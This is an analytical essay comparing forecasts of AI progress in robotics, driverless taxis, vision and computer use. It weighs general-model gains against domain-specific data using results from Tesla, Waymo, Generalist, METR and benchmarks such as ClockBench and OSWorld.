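Amodei's forecast is the best test in the table. If the "country of geniuses" arrived and robots were still clumsy three years later, that would count against his view. But the forecast period doesn't begin until 2028. Robots running households by 2030 could partly support both his view and Levine's, because Levine expects general models to supply common sense and working robots to supply more data.

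Robotics has not had Huang's "ChatGPT moment" if the phrase means a product that millions of people start using within weeks. The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* says the moment is still to come and notes that robots struggle with simple jobs such as untangling cables and chopping vegetables.

Other forecasts require more robots than companies could build in time. Brooks mentions the head of a humanoid robot company who expects the robots to be in 10% of US households, or roughly 13 million homes, by 2030. Tesla's eventual production target, as reported in September 2026, is about 20,000 robots a week. That is far above its current output, and even at that rate Tesla would need more than 12 years to build 13 million. Other companies would build some of them, but no improvement in language models would make it possible to build that many in four years.

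### Tesla's Optimus

Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, illustrates why production figures are a poor measure of ability. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) summarises a report by The Information that Tesla increased production from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter of 2026 to several hundred a week in August. Managers wanted a line that could make more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year.

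Tesla used most of these robots for testing, training and collecting data. The few that worked in its factories did specific, preprogrammed tasks in supervised areas. The hands were fragile, parts did not line up during assembly, and suppliers could not maintain quality at volume. Tesla planned to sell a different version, which still had to pass stricter durability and reliability tests.

A forecast of only the number of robots might therefore prove correct in 2027 even if the robots do almost nothing. Musk's 2024 forecast was better in this respect because it included the word "useful", although he did not define it.

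Musk's latest forecast puts large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027. EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026) gives a target capacity of a million robots a year for the factory in Fremont, California. But Hale (2026), in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*, points out that Musk did not say how many robots "at scale" means, and that Tesla's own report has a dash in place of a capacity figure for Optimus.

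### Robots outside the demonstration hall

Investors have funded humanoid robots before seeing proof that they are useful. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year* that by the end of November, venture funding for humanoid start-ups in 2026 was more than double the previous annual record. Andrei Danescu, who runs the warehouse-robot company Dexory, told Lichtenberg that demonstrations are easy to put together and that he would rather see a robot that has worked at a hundred sites for a year or two. Danescu has an interest in that test because he sells robots of that kind, but the test is sensible, and no humanoid in these sources has passed it.

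Videos of household robots are more common than trials with published success rates. One set of trials used challenges that the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed for humanoids in September 2025. The challenges covered doors, laundry, tools, fingertip work and wet or slippery jobs, and the harder ones included opening a lock with a key, peeling an orange and washing a greasy pan. Physical Intelligence tried many of them that December, after training its general robot model on several hours of recordings for each task. On average, the robots succeeded about half the time. They could not attempt the hardest laundry challenge, which involves a dress shirt with a sleeve turned inside out, because their grippers were too wide to fit inside the sleeve.

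These results are impressive for jobs that had looked years away, and nobody programmed the movements by hand. But they are far from what a household would accept. A robot that does ten chores a day with a 50% success rate would need help five times a day. At the 99.5% that Gobano reports for white towels, it would need help about once every 20 days. No robot has yet shown both Gobano's reliability and the variety of tasks that Physical Intelligence attempted.

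Robots built for narrow tasks have been reliable for years. A company that Brooks co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. A factory in Oregon recently retired a Sawyer robot, made by another of his companies, after 35,236 hours of operation, equivalent to four years of nonstop use. These machines show that motors and joints can last long enough if the work is simple. They can do little beyond their original jobs, so they are not evidence that general household robots are close.

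In January 2026, Brooks listed what humanoid companies had yet to show. Every in-person demonstration of a humanoid handling objects had relied on a remote operator, and every plan he knew of for robots in customers' homes included one. Battery life was measured in minutes, and the robots could not recharge themselves. Some of these are problems of intelligence, but better language models would not extend battery life.

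Brooks found even less progress on care for elderly people. In August he knew of no robot that could repeatedly help someone out of bed, wash them or help them use the toilet, not even one that did only one of these tasks. He thinks such a robot will arrive well after 2028. Companies have introduced lighter humanoids, which are safer when they fall, but these are too weak to support a person.

### Why driving had a head start

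If robots mainly lack data, driving is the obvious comparison, because people drive billions of miles as part of their normal lives and a car with cameras can record what the driver saw and did. 苏 (2026) reports in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* that Tesla had 1.74 million active subscriptions to its supervised driving software by October 2026. Those customers pay to use a system that can also collect data, and nobody has an equivalent arrangement for folding clothes.

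Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles autonomously, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. If they averaged 20 miles an hour, that is 10 million hours, about 1,000 times the 10,000 hours of robot data that Physical Intelligence collected for its first model.

But cars and household robots differ in more than data. Brooks notes that a driver controls only steering, power and braking, and he estimates that a humanoid has around 80 joints. A robot's hand also has to touch things, often with exactly the right force, whereas a car has to avoid them. Roads have lanes, signs and rules, unlike a child's bedroom. So the success of driverless cars is consistent with the data argument, but it doesn't show how well a household robot would do with 10 million hours of recordings.

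### Waymo's service

By September 2026 Waymo had opened its driverless service in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo does not publish the size of each local fleet, but Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg estimates, including more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. The ten largest fleets add up to at least 3,600 cars, compared with an estimated total of about 1,800 in August 2025.

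California requires more detailed reports, which Hubbard analysed for the third quarter of 2026.

| Waymo in California, July to September 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Rides | 4.08 million |
| Miles driven | 33.3 million |
| Share of miles with no passenger | 47.9% |
| Collisions, including any minor contact | 201, or 6.0 per million miles |
| Stops where a remote worker helped the car | 161,824, or about 4 per 100 rides |

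The collision rate was the lowest of the seven quarters for which the state has published comparable figures. It can't be compared directly with the rate for human drivers, because they rarely report minor scrapes. In Waymo's own comparison, which covers 127 million miles up to September 2025, the rate of crashes with serious injuries was about 90% below the human rate in the same areas. Waymo benefits from that finding, but serious crashes are much harder to leave out of the records than small ones.

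The cars still need human help. A remote worker helped a stopped car about once every 200 miles, and the rate per mile did not fall from the previous quarter. According to Brooks, Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 for tasks like closing a door that a passenger left open.

Self-driving services sometimes fail because of their support systems rather than the driving itself. In December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to cross, and a surge of requests created a backlog. Cars waiting for a reply blocked junctions. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed without confirmation more often.

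Waymo also stopped using freeways in May 2026, after what Brooks describes as a number of safety incidents, and began to return to them at the end of July. Despite such setbacks, its California rides in September were 50% higher than a year earlier.

### Tesla's status

Tesla is much further behind its own forecasts. Musk predicted in 2019 that there would be more than a million robotaxis within about a year. Tesla started a pilot service in Austin in June 2025, with a safety monitor in each car, and opened rides without monitors to the public in January 2026, nearly seven years after the prediction. *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后* (刘, 2026) reports that only about 20 Teslas were running without supervision in June 2026, although Musk had promised 500 cars in Austin by the end of 2025.

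The service then grew quickly. On 3 September, Tesla began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. By mid-November, Texas had 1,507 Tesla and 1,321 Waymo robotaxis on its register, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). Registered cars may not be carrying passengers, however. Later that month, riders had logged only 518 of the 1,107 Cybercabs on the register, according to Hale's *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026).

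Miles are a better measure than registrations. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) points out that Tesla passed Waymo in Austin for one week in October, but Waymo still drove seven times as many miles a week nationally. In December Tesla announced a total of 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari could not establish whether this included miles driven with a safety monitor on board.

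Tesla's safety record is too short to conclude much from. In July the company reported 380,000 unsupervised miles with what it called "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Waymo drove about that far in California in a single day. In Tesla's Austin pilot, cars with monitors had 17 known crashes between July 2025 and April 2026, two of which caused minor injuries.

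Tesla's original promise also covered cars that people already owned. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that Tesla now expects to bring unsupervised driving to customers' cars around the second quarter of 2027. Tesla has acknowledged that its older Hardware 3 computers can't support it, so some customers who paid for the feature will need new hardware or will never get it.

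### What general models did for driving

Waymo built its service mainly with methods designed for driving: detailed maps, laser sensors, large amounts of driving data and extensive testing. By the end of 2024, when GPT-4o still scored 5% on ARC-AGI-1, Waymo's San Francisco service felt to customers much like an ordinary taxi service.

Waymo's cars are a problem for the simplest version of the general-factor view. Their software cannot write an essay or prove a theorem, so its general capability is very low, and the general-factor equation would predict that it fails at driving. Yet it drives well enough to carry paying passengers. A domain can therefore catch up through its own data and engineering, without relying on progress in general models.

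General models might still speed up later progress. In 2024 Waymo published EMMA, a research model built on Google's Gemini. EMMA could plan a route through traffic from camera images, but it could process only a few frames at a time, did not use laser sensors, and needed a lot of computing power. It showed that a general model's knowledge can be useful for driving, but it did not run Waymo's taxi service.

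Tesla relies more heavily on one large network that learns to turn camera images into driving decisions. The roboticist Chris Paxton calls this a bet that Tesla can expand to new cities faster than Waymo (*Cybercab Scale-up*, 2026). Wayve, a company with a similar approach, once drove through 90 cities in 90 days. If Tesla succeeds, that will support Sutton's bitter lesson, since a general learning method will have replaced a lot of hand-built engineering. It won't show that skill at language or mathematics transfers to driving, because Tesla trains the network on driving. The Cybercab also contains Grok, a general chatbot, but Tesla presents it as a way for passengers to work or entertain themselves.

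The growth of Tesla's fleet after June 2026 suggests that software had been limiting its expansion. Musk had said the company was waiting for version 15 of its driving software before expanding. In October, Tesla's head of AI said the robotaxis were already running the software that customers would get as version 15. Tesla had plenty of Model Y cars throughout, so a vehicle shortage can't explain why only 20 were running unsupervised in June. It is not publicly known whether the new software improved because of better driving data, a larger network or ideas from general AI research.

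### Why forecasts failed

A robot may miss its deadline because it can't do the task at all or can't do it reliably enough, or because its maker can't build it or get permission to use it. These causes have different implications for the general-capability and domain-bottleneck views.

The first group includes two of Brooks's examples, helping an elderly person out of bed and carrying a parcel from a van into a house. In 2018 he predicted that nobody would deploy a robot that could do the parcel task before 2028, and he has since seen no plausible demonstration. He points out that even today's food-delivery robots involve at least three people per delivery: one to load the food, one to take it out and one to take control remotely if something goes wrong. General AI progress has not yet produced either skill, which fits the domain-bottleneck view but also fits a general-factor view with a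 high threshold.

Most of the failed driving forecasts were wrong about reliability. Cars could drive themselves through ordinary traffic in 2017, but companies could not remove the human driver until the cars could handle rare situations. A system that makes a serious mistake once every 1,000 miles looks excellent in a half-hour test drive, but a fleet that covers 33.3 million miles in a quarter would make 33,300 such mistakes. This is why people who saw good demonstrations were so often wrong about dates. The same problem may be the best guide to the future of household robots that succeed half the time today, although their mistakes, such as dropping a sock, are easier to tolerate than car crashes.

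Regulation and manufacturing explain other delays. Musk wanted robotaxis in Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston by the end of 2025, but Brooks reports that Tesla appeared unable to get permits even for supervised services there. 苏 describes 21 requests that the US road-safety regulator sent Tesla in 2026 about how it had certified that the Cybercab meets federal standards. Tesla could not answer those requests by improving its AI model. Such delays count against a forecast about deployment, but they are not evidence of a bottleneck in ability.

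Optimus belongs in all three groups because it lacks general skills, its hands break, and its suppliers struggle to make the parts. Tesla could fix the last two problems and still have a robot that can do few tasks.

### Where the sceptics were wrong

Brooks's clearest mistake was about how soon Tesla's Cybercab service could start. In January 2026 he wrote that the company was "not on a path to becoming a real service" and that he would not be surprised if the Cybercab, its taxi without a steering wheel, never appeared. Eight months later, members of the public were riding in Cybercabs in Austin. In August Brooks had written that Tesla's gold-painted taxis all had a human driver inside or in a car following behind, which may have been true of the tests he had in mind but was soon out of date. The fleet is still small compared with Waymo's and its safety record is short, so he could still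 be right that it will fail as a business.

He also underestimated Waymo. In 2018 he predicted that no driverless taxi service would let people choose where to get in and out in a major US city before 2032. On 1 January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this" eight years early. He puts the prediction in a separate category, "hemming and hawing", rather than counting it as a miss, because remote workers help the cars and the cars will stop in fewer places than human drivers will.

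His objection is partly fair, since companies had promised cars that needed no help, but the amount of help matters. In January 2026 he wrote that people believed remote workers stepped in every few miles. California's figures for that summer show one assisted stop about every 200 miles, though they may leave out help given to moving cars. A taxi that drives itself for 200 miles between such stops is much closer to what companies promised than to a remotely driven car. The 2018 prediction was wrong by about eight years for someone who used it to decide whether to train as a taxi driver in San Francisco.

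The prediction about 50 cities is safer, but Brooks's argument for it has weakened. Waymo served five cities at the start of 2026, and he expected it to reach ten by the end of the year, so it would have had to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach 50. It had reached 14 by September, so it would now have to grow about three and a half times, which is still unlikely in a single year. Brooks also noted in January that Waymo had made no promises about cities with heavy snow. Waymo opened in Denver that September, but that doesn't show how well its cars will handle the winter.

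Brooks's dates for home robots have held up better. In 2018 he predicted that before 2026 nobody would demonstrate, even in a laboratory, a robot that could get around the steps and clutter of almost any US home. As of August 2026, he had not seen one. He wrote that the "homes" in company videos were film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people. He had expected an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035, and he now thinks both dates may have been too hopeful.

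## What improves robots: stronger general models or more robot data

The general-factor and domain-bottleneck views disagree about whether robots need better general models or more robot data. By late 2026, several groups had changed one while holding the other fixed, and both changes improved performance. Stronger general models helped most when a task was unfamiliar or demonstrations were scarce, while the highest success rates came from very large collections of recorded physical work.

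### How a vision-language-action model works

Most of these tests use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Developers usually build one in four steps:

1. They take a general vision-language model that has already trained on text and images from the web. It breaks the camera picture and an instruction such as "put the towel in the basket" into tokens, then turns each token into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context.
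2. They collect demonstrations, typically by having a person steer a robot through a task while software records the images, joint positions and movements.
3. They add an output that produces movements instead of words.
4. They train the system on the demonstrations until its movements resemble the recorded ones.

Google's RT-2, from 2023, was an influential early example. It wrote each movement as a string of tokens, as if robot commands were another language, whereas an earlier Google system, SayCan, had used a language model only to choose between ready-made skills. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* credits RT-2 with handling much of the same variety of tasks, but calls its successor clumsy and jerky. Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *GigaBrain-0.7* that producing movements token by token also becomes slow for robots with many joints.

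Many newer systems therefore have a separate "action head" that generates a short sequence of movements all at once. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleVLA*, trained theirs with a common method called flow matching. For each demonstrated movement A, the training program picks a random movement ε and blends the two:

blend = (1 − τ)ε + τA

As τ goes from 0 to 1, the blend changes from pure noise into the demonstrated movement. The action head takes the blend, the value of τ and the general model's output, and learns to predict A − ε, the change that would turn the noise into the demonstrated movement. Suppose the correct movement is 3 cm to the right and the random starting point is 1 cm to the left, at −1. The difference is 4 cm, and adding a quarter of it four times moves the point from −1 to 0, 1, 2 and then 3. In one set of simulated tests, the robot generated 16 movements this way,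 carried out eight, and then observed the scene again.

### The same robot data with a better general model

In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) turned nine general models, with about 2 to 31 billion parameters, into robot controllers. They added less than 1% new parameters to each model and trained them all on the same demonstrations. They compared each controller's success in simulation with the original model's scores on ordinary tests, such as answering questions about pictures.

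| Simulated test | What the robot does | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Calvin | up to five tabletop tasks in a row, in a scene with new colours | 0.84 |
| SimplerEnv | picks up or stacks objects, after training on real-robot recordings | −0.36 |
| Libero | ten long tabletop tasks | −0.19 |

On SimplerEnv, the smallest model, KosMos-2, scored highest at 60.4%, and the largest scored 44.8%. With only nine models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.4, and three of the models' general scores were only rough estimates. The results make a relationship as close as the one on Calvin unlikely for the other two tests, but they don't show that general ability is useless.

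General training still mattered a lot. When the researchers trained one of the models from scratch on robot data alone, the average number of Calvin's five tasks it completed fell from 3.9 to 1.4, and its SimplerEnv score fell from 48% to 16%.

Vision was the weak point. The same model's SimplerEnv score halved when the researchers kept the part that processes images fixed during robot training, while fixing the part that represents words made almost no difference. In another model, they first trained the image part to predict real robot movements. With the image part fixed during robot training, that model scored 45.7%, compared with 27.6% without the earlier training. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports similar gains, of 7.6 to 21.4 points, from giving the general model extra robot-oriented training and changing nothing else.

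Training models to answer questions about robots did not make them better at controlling robots. Training on one set of such questions improved a model's score on similar questions by 60%, but its Calvin result slipped from 3.86 tasks to 3.76. This is a reason for caution about the tests of physical reasoning that correlated so strongly with general capability, since a model can get better at them without becoming a better robot controller.

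Yu and colleagues tested a much wider range of sizes and got a more favourable result for general models. They attached the same action head to models with 2 billion to 552 billion parameters, left the general models unchanged, and varied the number of demonstrations. These are success rates on a set of simulated tasks that depend on understanding the instruction:

| Demonstrations per task | 2 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion | 552 billion |
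|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.4% | 60.6% | 61.2% | 77.4% |
| 10 | 55.0% | 70.0% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| 25 | 85.2% | 83.0% | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 50 | 85.6% | 88.6% | 95.2% | 95.4% |

In this table, a bigger general model nearly doubled the success rate with just five demonstrations. Under the strict bottleneck equation, in which only the scarcer input counts, the shortage of data should have prevented that gain. The results fit the softer version much better, in which a strong general model partly makes up for scarce data.

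In simulated kitchens that the robot had not trained in, data mattered more. Going from 30 to 100 demonstrations per task raised the smaller models' scores from 22–26% to 43–46%, with almost no difference between models with 2 billion and 32 billion parameters. The 552-billion-parameter model rose from 30.7% to 54.9%. Its lead grew with more data, so in this case model size and data each made the other more useful.

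All the gains above 32 billion parameters come from one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It differs from the others in maker, design, training data and size, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered. It also receives more tokens per observation, although *VLM4VLA* found that sharper images did not improve control.

A real two-armed robot had to pick up a phone charger, pass it from one hand to the other and plug it in. The 2-billion-parameter model succeeded in 4 of 10 trials and the largest model in 9. If both were equally good, chance would produce a gap that big about 6% of the time. The researchers also tried the general model inside π0.5, a system from Physical Intelligence that can operate in unfamiliar homes. That model is far smaller than DeepSeek's but had trained on a large amount of robot data, and it succeeded in 8 of 10 trials. When the researchers moved the charger or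 the socket, the scores were 5, 7 and 8 out of 15. Training on robot data therefore produced most of the improvement that the huge general model did.

### General models with no robot training

A more extreme test leaves out the robot training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, had general models set each target position for a simulated robot's hands, while ordinary software worked out the joint movements. They used RoboDojo, a set of 42 tasks, and compared the results with those of 40 models built for robots.

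| | All tasks | Open-ended tasks | Precision tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 22.5% | 31.0% | 4.0% |
| DM0.5, the best robot model overall | 19.3% | 2.1% | 16.8% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 13.9% | 3.6% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.9% | 2.8% | 0.0% |

Astra received written task descriptions that the robot models did not, so the comparison somewhat favours it. But GPT-5.5 received the same descriptions and almost always failed. Astra also made the large jump on ARC-AGI-3. This fits the general-factor view, which predicts that one general advance will help very different lagging domains, although outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI had trained Astra on robot tasks. Claude models have improved more gradually on Anthropic's own robot-control benchmark, with scores ranging from 0.115 for Opus 4 to 0.389 for Mythos Preview.

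Astra's skills were also uneven. It pushed a T-shaped block into place in 60% of attempts, a task on which no robot model exceeded 1%. But it failed every time it tried to insert tubes into a rack, while the best robot model succeeded 59% of the time.

Robot data helped even Astra. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested the model after it had studied each task's demonstrations and written itself notes and helper programs, with no change to the model itself. In the paper's setup, this preparation raised Astra's RoboDojo score from 15.6% to 29.7%. When Astra also reviewed movements proposed by π0.5, which scored 6.9% alone, success reached 54.2%. With the notes and up to ten times the usual number of steps, Astra reached 81.9% without π0.5.

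These scores depend on a simulated world that pauses while the model computes. RoboDojo's standard limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of movement, but Astra computed for 55 minutes on average. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), a separate test by the robotics company Galbot, reports that 30 seconds of simulated walking took 250 calls to the model at about 40 seconds each, or 2.8 hours in total.

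On real robots, Astra placed rigid objects correctly in 17 of 18 trials without demonstrations. It folded cloth in 2 of 4 trials on one robot arm and failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. The charger experiment used different robots and plugs, so the scores are not directly comparable, but its controller, which had trained on demonstrations, usually succeeded at a kind of task that Astra failed at in every trial. In a simulated apartment, Astra correctly decided to turn off the stove once an egg had set, but the egg had charred by the time it did so.

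### More data for the robot model

The strongest evidence for data comes from the startup Generalist. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025) describes training on 270,000 hours of recorded physical work. In April 2026 the company announced GEN-1, which it trained from scratch on more than 500,000 hours. People wearing low-cost recording devices produced the data while doing millions of activities, and none of it came from robots. Developers then needed only about one hour of robot data for each new task.

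| Task | GEN-0's design, no pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The rise from 19% to 64% is good evidence that data helps, since the two systems differ only in their pretraining. But the extra recordings explain an unknown part of the rise to 99%, because Generalist also improved its training methods, added reinforcement learning and changed how the model runs. The company sells access to its models and chose which tasks to publish, and it acknowledges that other tasks have not reached 99%.

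Generalist also reports a scaling law, a formula that predicts how errors shrink as data grow:

L = (c / D)^α

L is the error in predicting the next movement, D is the amount of pretraining data, and c and α are constants fitted to each task. Cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as much data if α is 0.5, but ten billion times as much if α is 0.1. The law held only for models that were big enough. A model with 1 billion parameters stopped benefiting from extra data early, while one with 7 billion kept improving.

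Ye and colleagues also found that prediction error fell consistently as they added robot data. But a low prediction error doesn't guarantee that a robot will complete its task. In the charger experiment, the smallest and largest models had similar errors on recorded movements, yet one plugged in the charger 4 times and the other 9 times. A forecaster could therefore predict the error correctly and still be wrong about when robots will be able to do the task.

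A large dataset also does not ensure good results on unfamiliar tasks. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 trained on more than 100,000 hours of recordings but succeeded in only 3.6% of RoboDojo's open-ended tasks.

### How much of the data gap remains

Goldberg compared one year of robot data with a vision-language model's 100,000 years. Collections much larger than that one year now exist. The table converts hours to years of nonstop recording by dividing by 8,766.

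| Collection | Source of the recordings | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest in Goldberg's 2025 estimate | robots under remote control | 8,766 | 1 |
| GigaBrain-0.7 | 16 kinds of robot body | 37,000 | 4 |
| LingBot-VLA 2.0 | robots and first-person human video | 60,000 | 7 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | people using hand-held tools | 100,000 | 11 |
| Ambi Robotics | parcel-sorting robots at work | 193,000 | 22 |
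| Generalist, April 2026 | people wearing recording devices | 500,000 | 57 |
| Nvidia, November 2026 | people, with head and hand tracking | 1,000,000 | 114 |

Generalist reported in November 2025 that it was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. Its total then grew by at least 230,000 hours in five months, or roughly 10,500 a week, which is consistent with that figure. Goldberg's 100,000 years is 877 million hours, so at a constant 10,000 hours a week:

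877,000,000 / 10,000 = 87,700 weeks, or about 1,700 years

If the company instead doubled its rate every year, starting from 520,000 hours in the first year, it would reach that total in about 11 years. Several companies could reach it sooner by pooling their data, but they are competitors.

Goldberg's target of 100,000 years of data may also be wrong. Most of the largest collections lack the motor commands he required, yet GEN-1 reached 99% on several tasks with less than 100 years of human recordings, plus an hour of robot data per task. No one yet knows how much data a robot would need to handle thousands of household tasks without extra practice for each.

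Generalist's own experiments also confirm that hours are a poor measure, since the quality and diversity of the recordings mattered more than their volume.

### The 2025 debate over data

Tedrake and Billard disagreed about demonstrations in a debate at ICRA, a leading robotics conference, on the motion that data will solve robotics and automation. Tedrake, Daniela Rus and Animesh Garg argued for it, and Billard, Leslie Kaelbling and Frank Park argued against. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) is a version of the debate later published in Science Robotics. *Will Data Solve Robotics?* (2025), a roboticist's notes on the video, reports that the speakers defended assigned sides and that all six personally favoured some mixture of data and mathematical models. Their speeches are therefore useful as a guide to the best arguments but don't show how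 expert opinion divides.

Rus made the best argument for the motion when she said that nobody can derive a job like folding laundry from the laws of physics. According to MIT CSAIL, she thinks robots have to learn such work from experience, including the rare moments when an ingredient slips or a tool is misaligned. Her lab records volunteers' fingertip pressure, gaze and muscle movements as they cook, so that robots can learn how people recover from such problems.

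Park's argument against relying on more data is the best one: a system that generalises to more than 99% of situations can still fail disastrously in the rest, as a self-driving car might. Billard added that only data containing something new is informative, so collecting ever more data is wasteful. If rare failures are the problem, most new recordings will show situations the robot can already handle.

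Generalist's results the following April support Rus's side for simple, repeated jobs, but they don't address Park's argument. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, or about 2,400 boxes in an eight-hour shift without pauses. At a 99% success rate, it would spoil about 24 of them. That failure rate may be acceptable in a warehouse, but not for a robot that lifts patients.

### What more data might not fix

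High reliability is hard even to measure. Generalist's robot packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row without help. If that run was typical, the failure rate is probably below 0.2%. Its run of 86 T-shirts is consistent with a failure rate as high as 3.5%. To show that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, a company would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure, and would have to repeat the test for each kind of task.

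The need for touch is less clear than Brooks suggests. In the charger experiment, the robot aligned and inserted a plug using three cameras and readings of its own position. But the insertion alone took a median of 58 seconds with the best model, and success fell to about half when the charger or socket was in an unfamiliar place. Even Tedrake said that robots need force and touch sensors. Recordings from people's hands can teach a robot how much pressure to apply only if the recording devices measure pressure and the robot can sense it.

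Hands and motors also limit what robots can do. During the Astra tests, finger joints on one robot stalled under load and reached 62 °C, which interrupted the attempt. Another robot's torso overheated, ending both trials of collecting flowers. A better controller might learn to grip more gently, but it couldn't make a weak motor strong enough to lift a person. But better hands may not make existing data obsolete. GEN-1's pretraining included no robots, and it needed only about an hour of practice to adapt to both a task and the robot's body.

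## Vision, computer use and learning on the job

A robot may fail at laundry because of its software, data, sense of touch or hands. Reading a clock, filling in a spreadsheet and learning from last month's mistakes don't need a body, so they show how far AI can lag for reasons other than physical limitations.

### Time horizons outside software

The widest comparison of domains on a single scale is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, had already measured time horizons on software tasks. For other domains it ran no new tests. It took nine existing benchmarks, estimated how long people need for the tasks, and fitted this curve to the models' scores:

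p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here p is the model's success rate on tasks that take a person time t, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

In software, science questions and contest mathematics, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, which doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through web pages and screens were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, so they were about two years behind. The horizon of Tesla's supervised driving software doubled much more slowly, about every 20 months.

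The growth rates matter more than the size of the gaps. A horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold in two years, while one that doubles every 20 months grows 2.3-fold. Computer use stayed a steady distance behind the strong domains, as the general-factor equation predicts for a domain with a higher difficulty. Driving was falling further behind, but that figure comes from Tesla owners' reports of how far their cars drove before they took over, and METR thought Waymo's driverless service was probably far ahead.

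METR could not produce a useful time horizon for video because questions about longer clips were not much harder. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about clips shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about clips of 30 to 60 minutes.

METR also had very few domains with short horizons, so it could not tell whether such domains usually catch up or stagnate. In its more recent *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

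### Reading clocks and other visual tests

ClockBench tests models on tasks that people find easy. The models must read analogue clocks, including some that show impossible times, and then do things like add an hour or turn a hand.

| | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 13.3% | 89.1% |
| Later leaderboard | 39.4% | 90.7% |
| AI Index Report 2026 | 50.1% | 90.1% |

The first row comes from The Decoder, the second from *Clock Bench* and the third from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.3% in the first and 18.9% in the second, so differences of a few points between rows mean little. Even so, the best models closed nearly half the gap within months.

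The leaderboard ranking is a problem for the general-factor view. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, but GPT-5 Pro, which reasons for much longer, scored 11.1%. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL scored 39.4% in its ordinary version and 14.4% in its "Thinking" version. Extra reasoning had greatly improved results in mathematics and on ARC-AGI-1, but the versions that reasoned more did worse on clocks. ClockBench suggests that reading clocks requires reasoning about the image itself, which models that reason in text may be poorly equipped to do.

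ZeroBench shows a similar pattern. Its 100 questions require several visual steps, such as adding up the price of every item on a menu photographed at an awkward angle. All 20 models in the original results scored 0% with one attempt at each question. On 334 easier questions about the individual steps, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 19.9% and the older GPT-4o scored 21.2%. ZeroBench is weaker evidence than the clock scores that AI lags behind people in vision, because its questions were written to be too hard for models and it reports no human score.

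Some visual skills improved suddenly in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.19 and Astra 0.84 at transcribing printed string quartets, where 1 is a perfect copy. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right button or menu in a screenshot of professional software, the score rose from 76.9% to 92.7%. The jump in reading music could mean that general capability passed a threshold, or that OpenAI trained Astra on sheet music. The published scores are not enough to tell which.

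The clock scores are older than Astra, so that gap may have narrowed since. Good scores on screenshots also don't show whether models see well enough for medicine. In late 2025, Mollick wrote in One Useful Thing that reading medical images was a weakness that still kept AI from replacing doctors.

### Operating a computer

*OSWorld*, released in 2024, gives a model a virtual computer and 369 tasks in ordinary programs and websites. A program then checks whether the final files and settings are correct. According to Steel.dev, people completed 72.4% of the tasks and the best early model completed 12.2%.

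In a sample of 550 early computer-use failures that METR cites, more than 75% involved inaccurate mouse clicks, often after the model had planned the right steps.

In 2025 the best system reached 42.5%, and Epoch AI expected scores above 85% by the end of the year. That forecast was too early by up to six months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 66% by February 2026, and GPT-5.4 then passed the human score with 75.0%, as AIgazine reported. By June, R&D World (2026) listed Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 85.4%.

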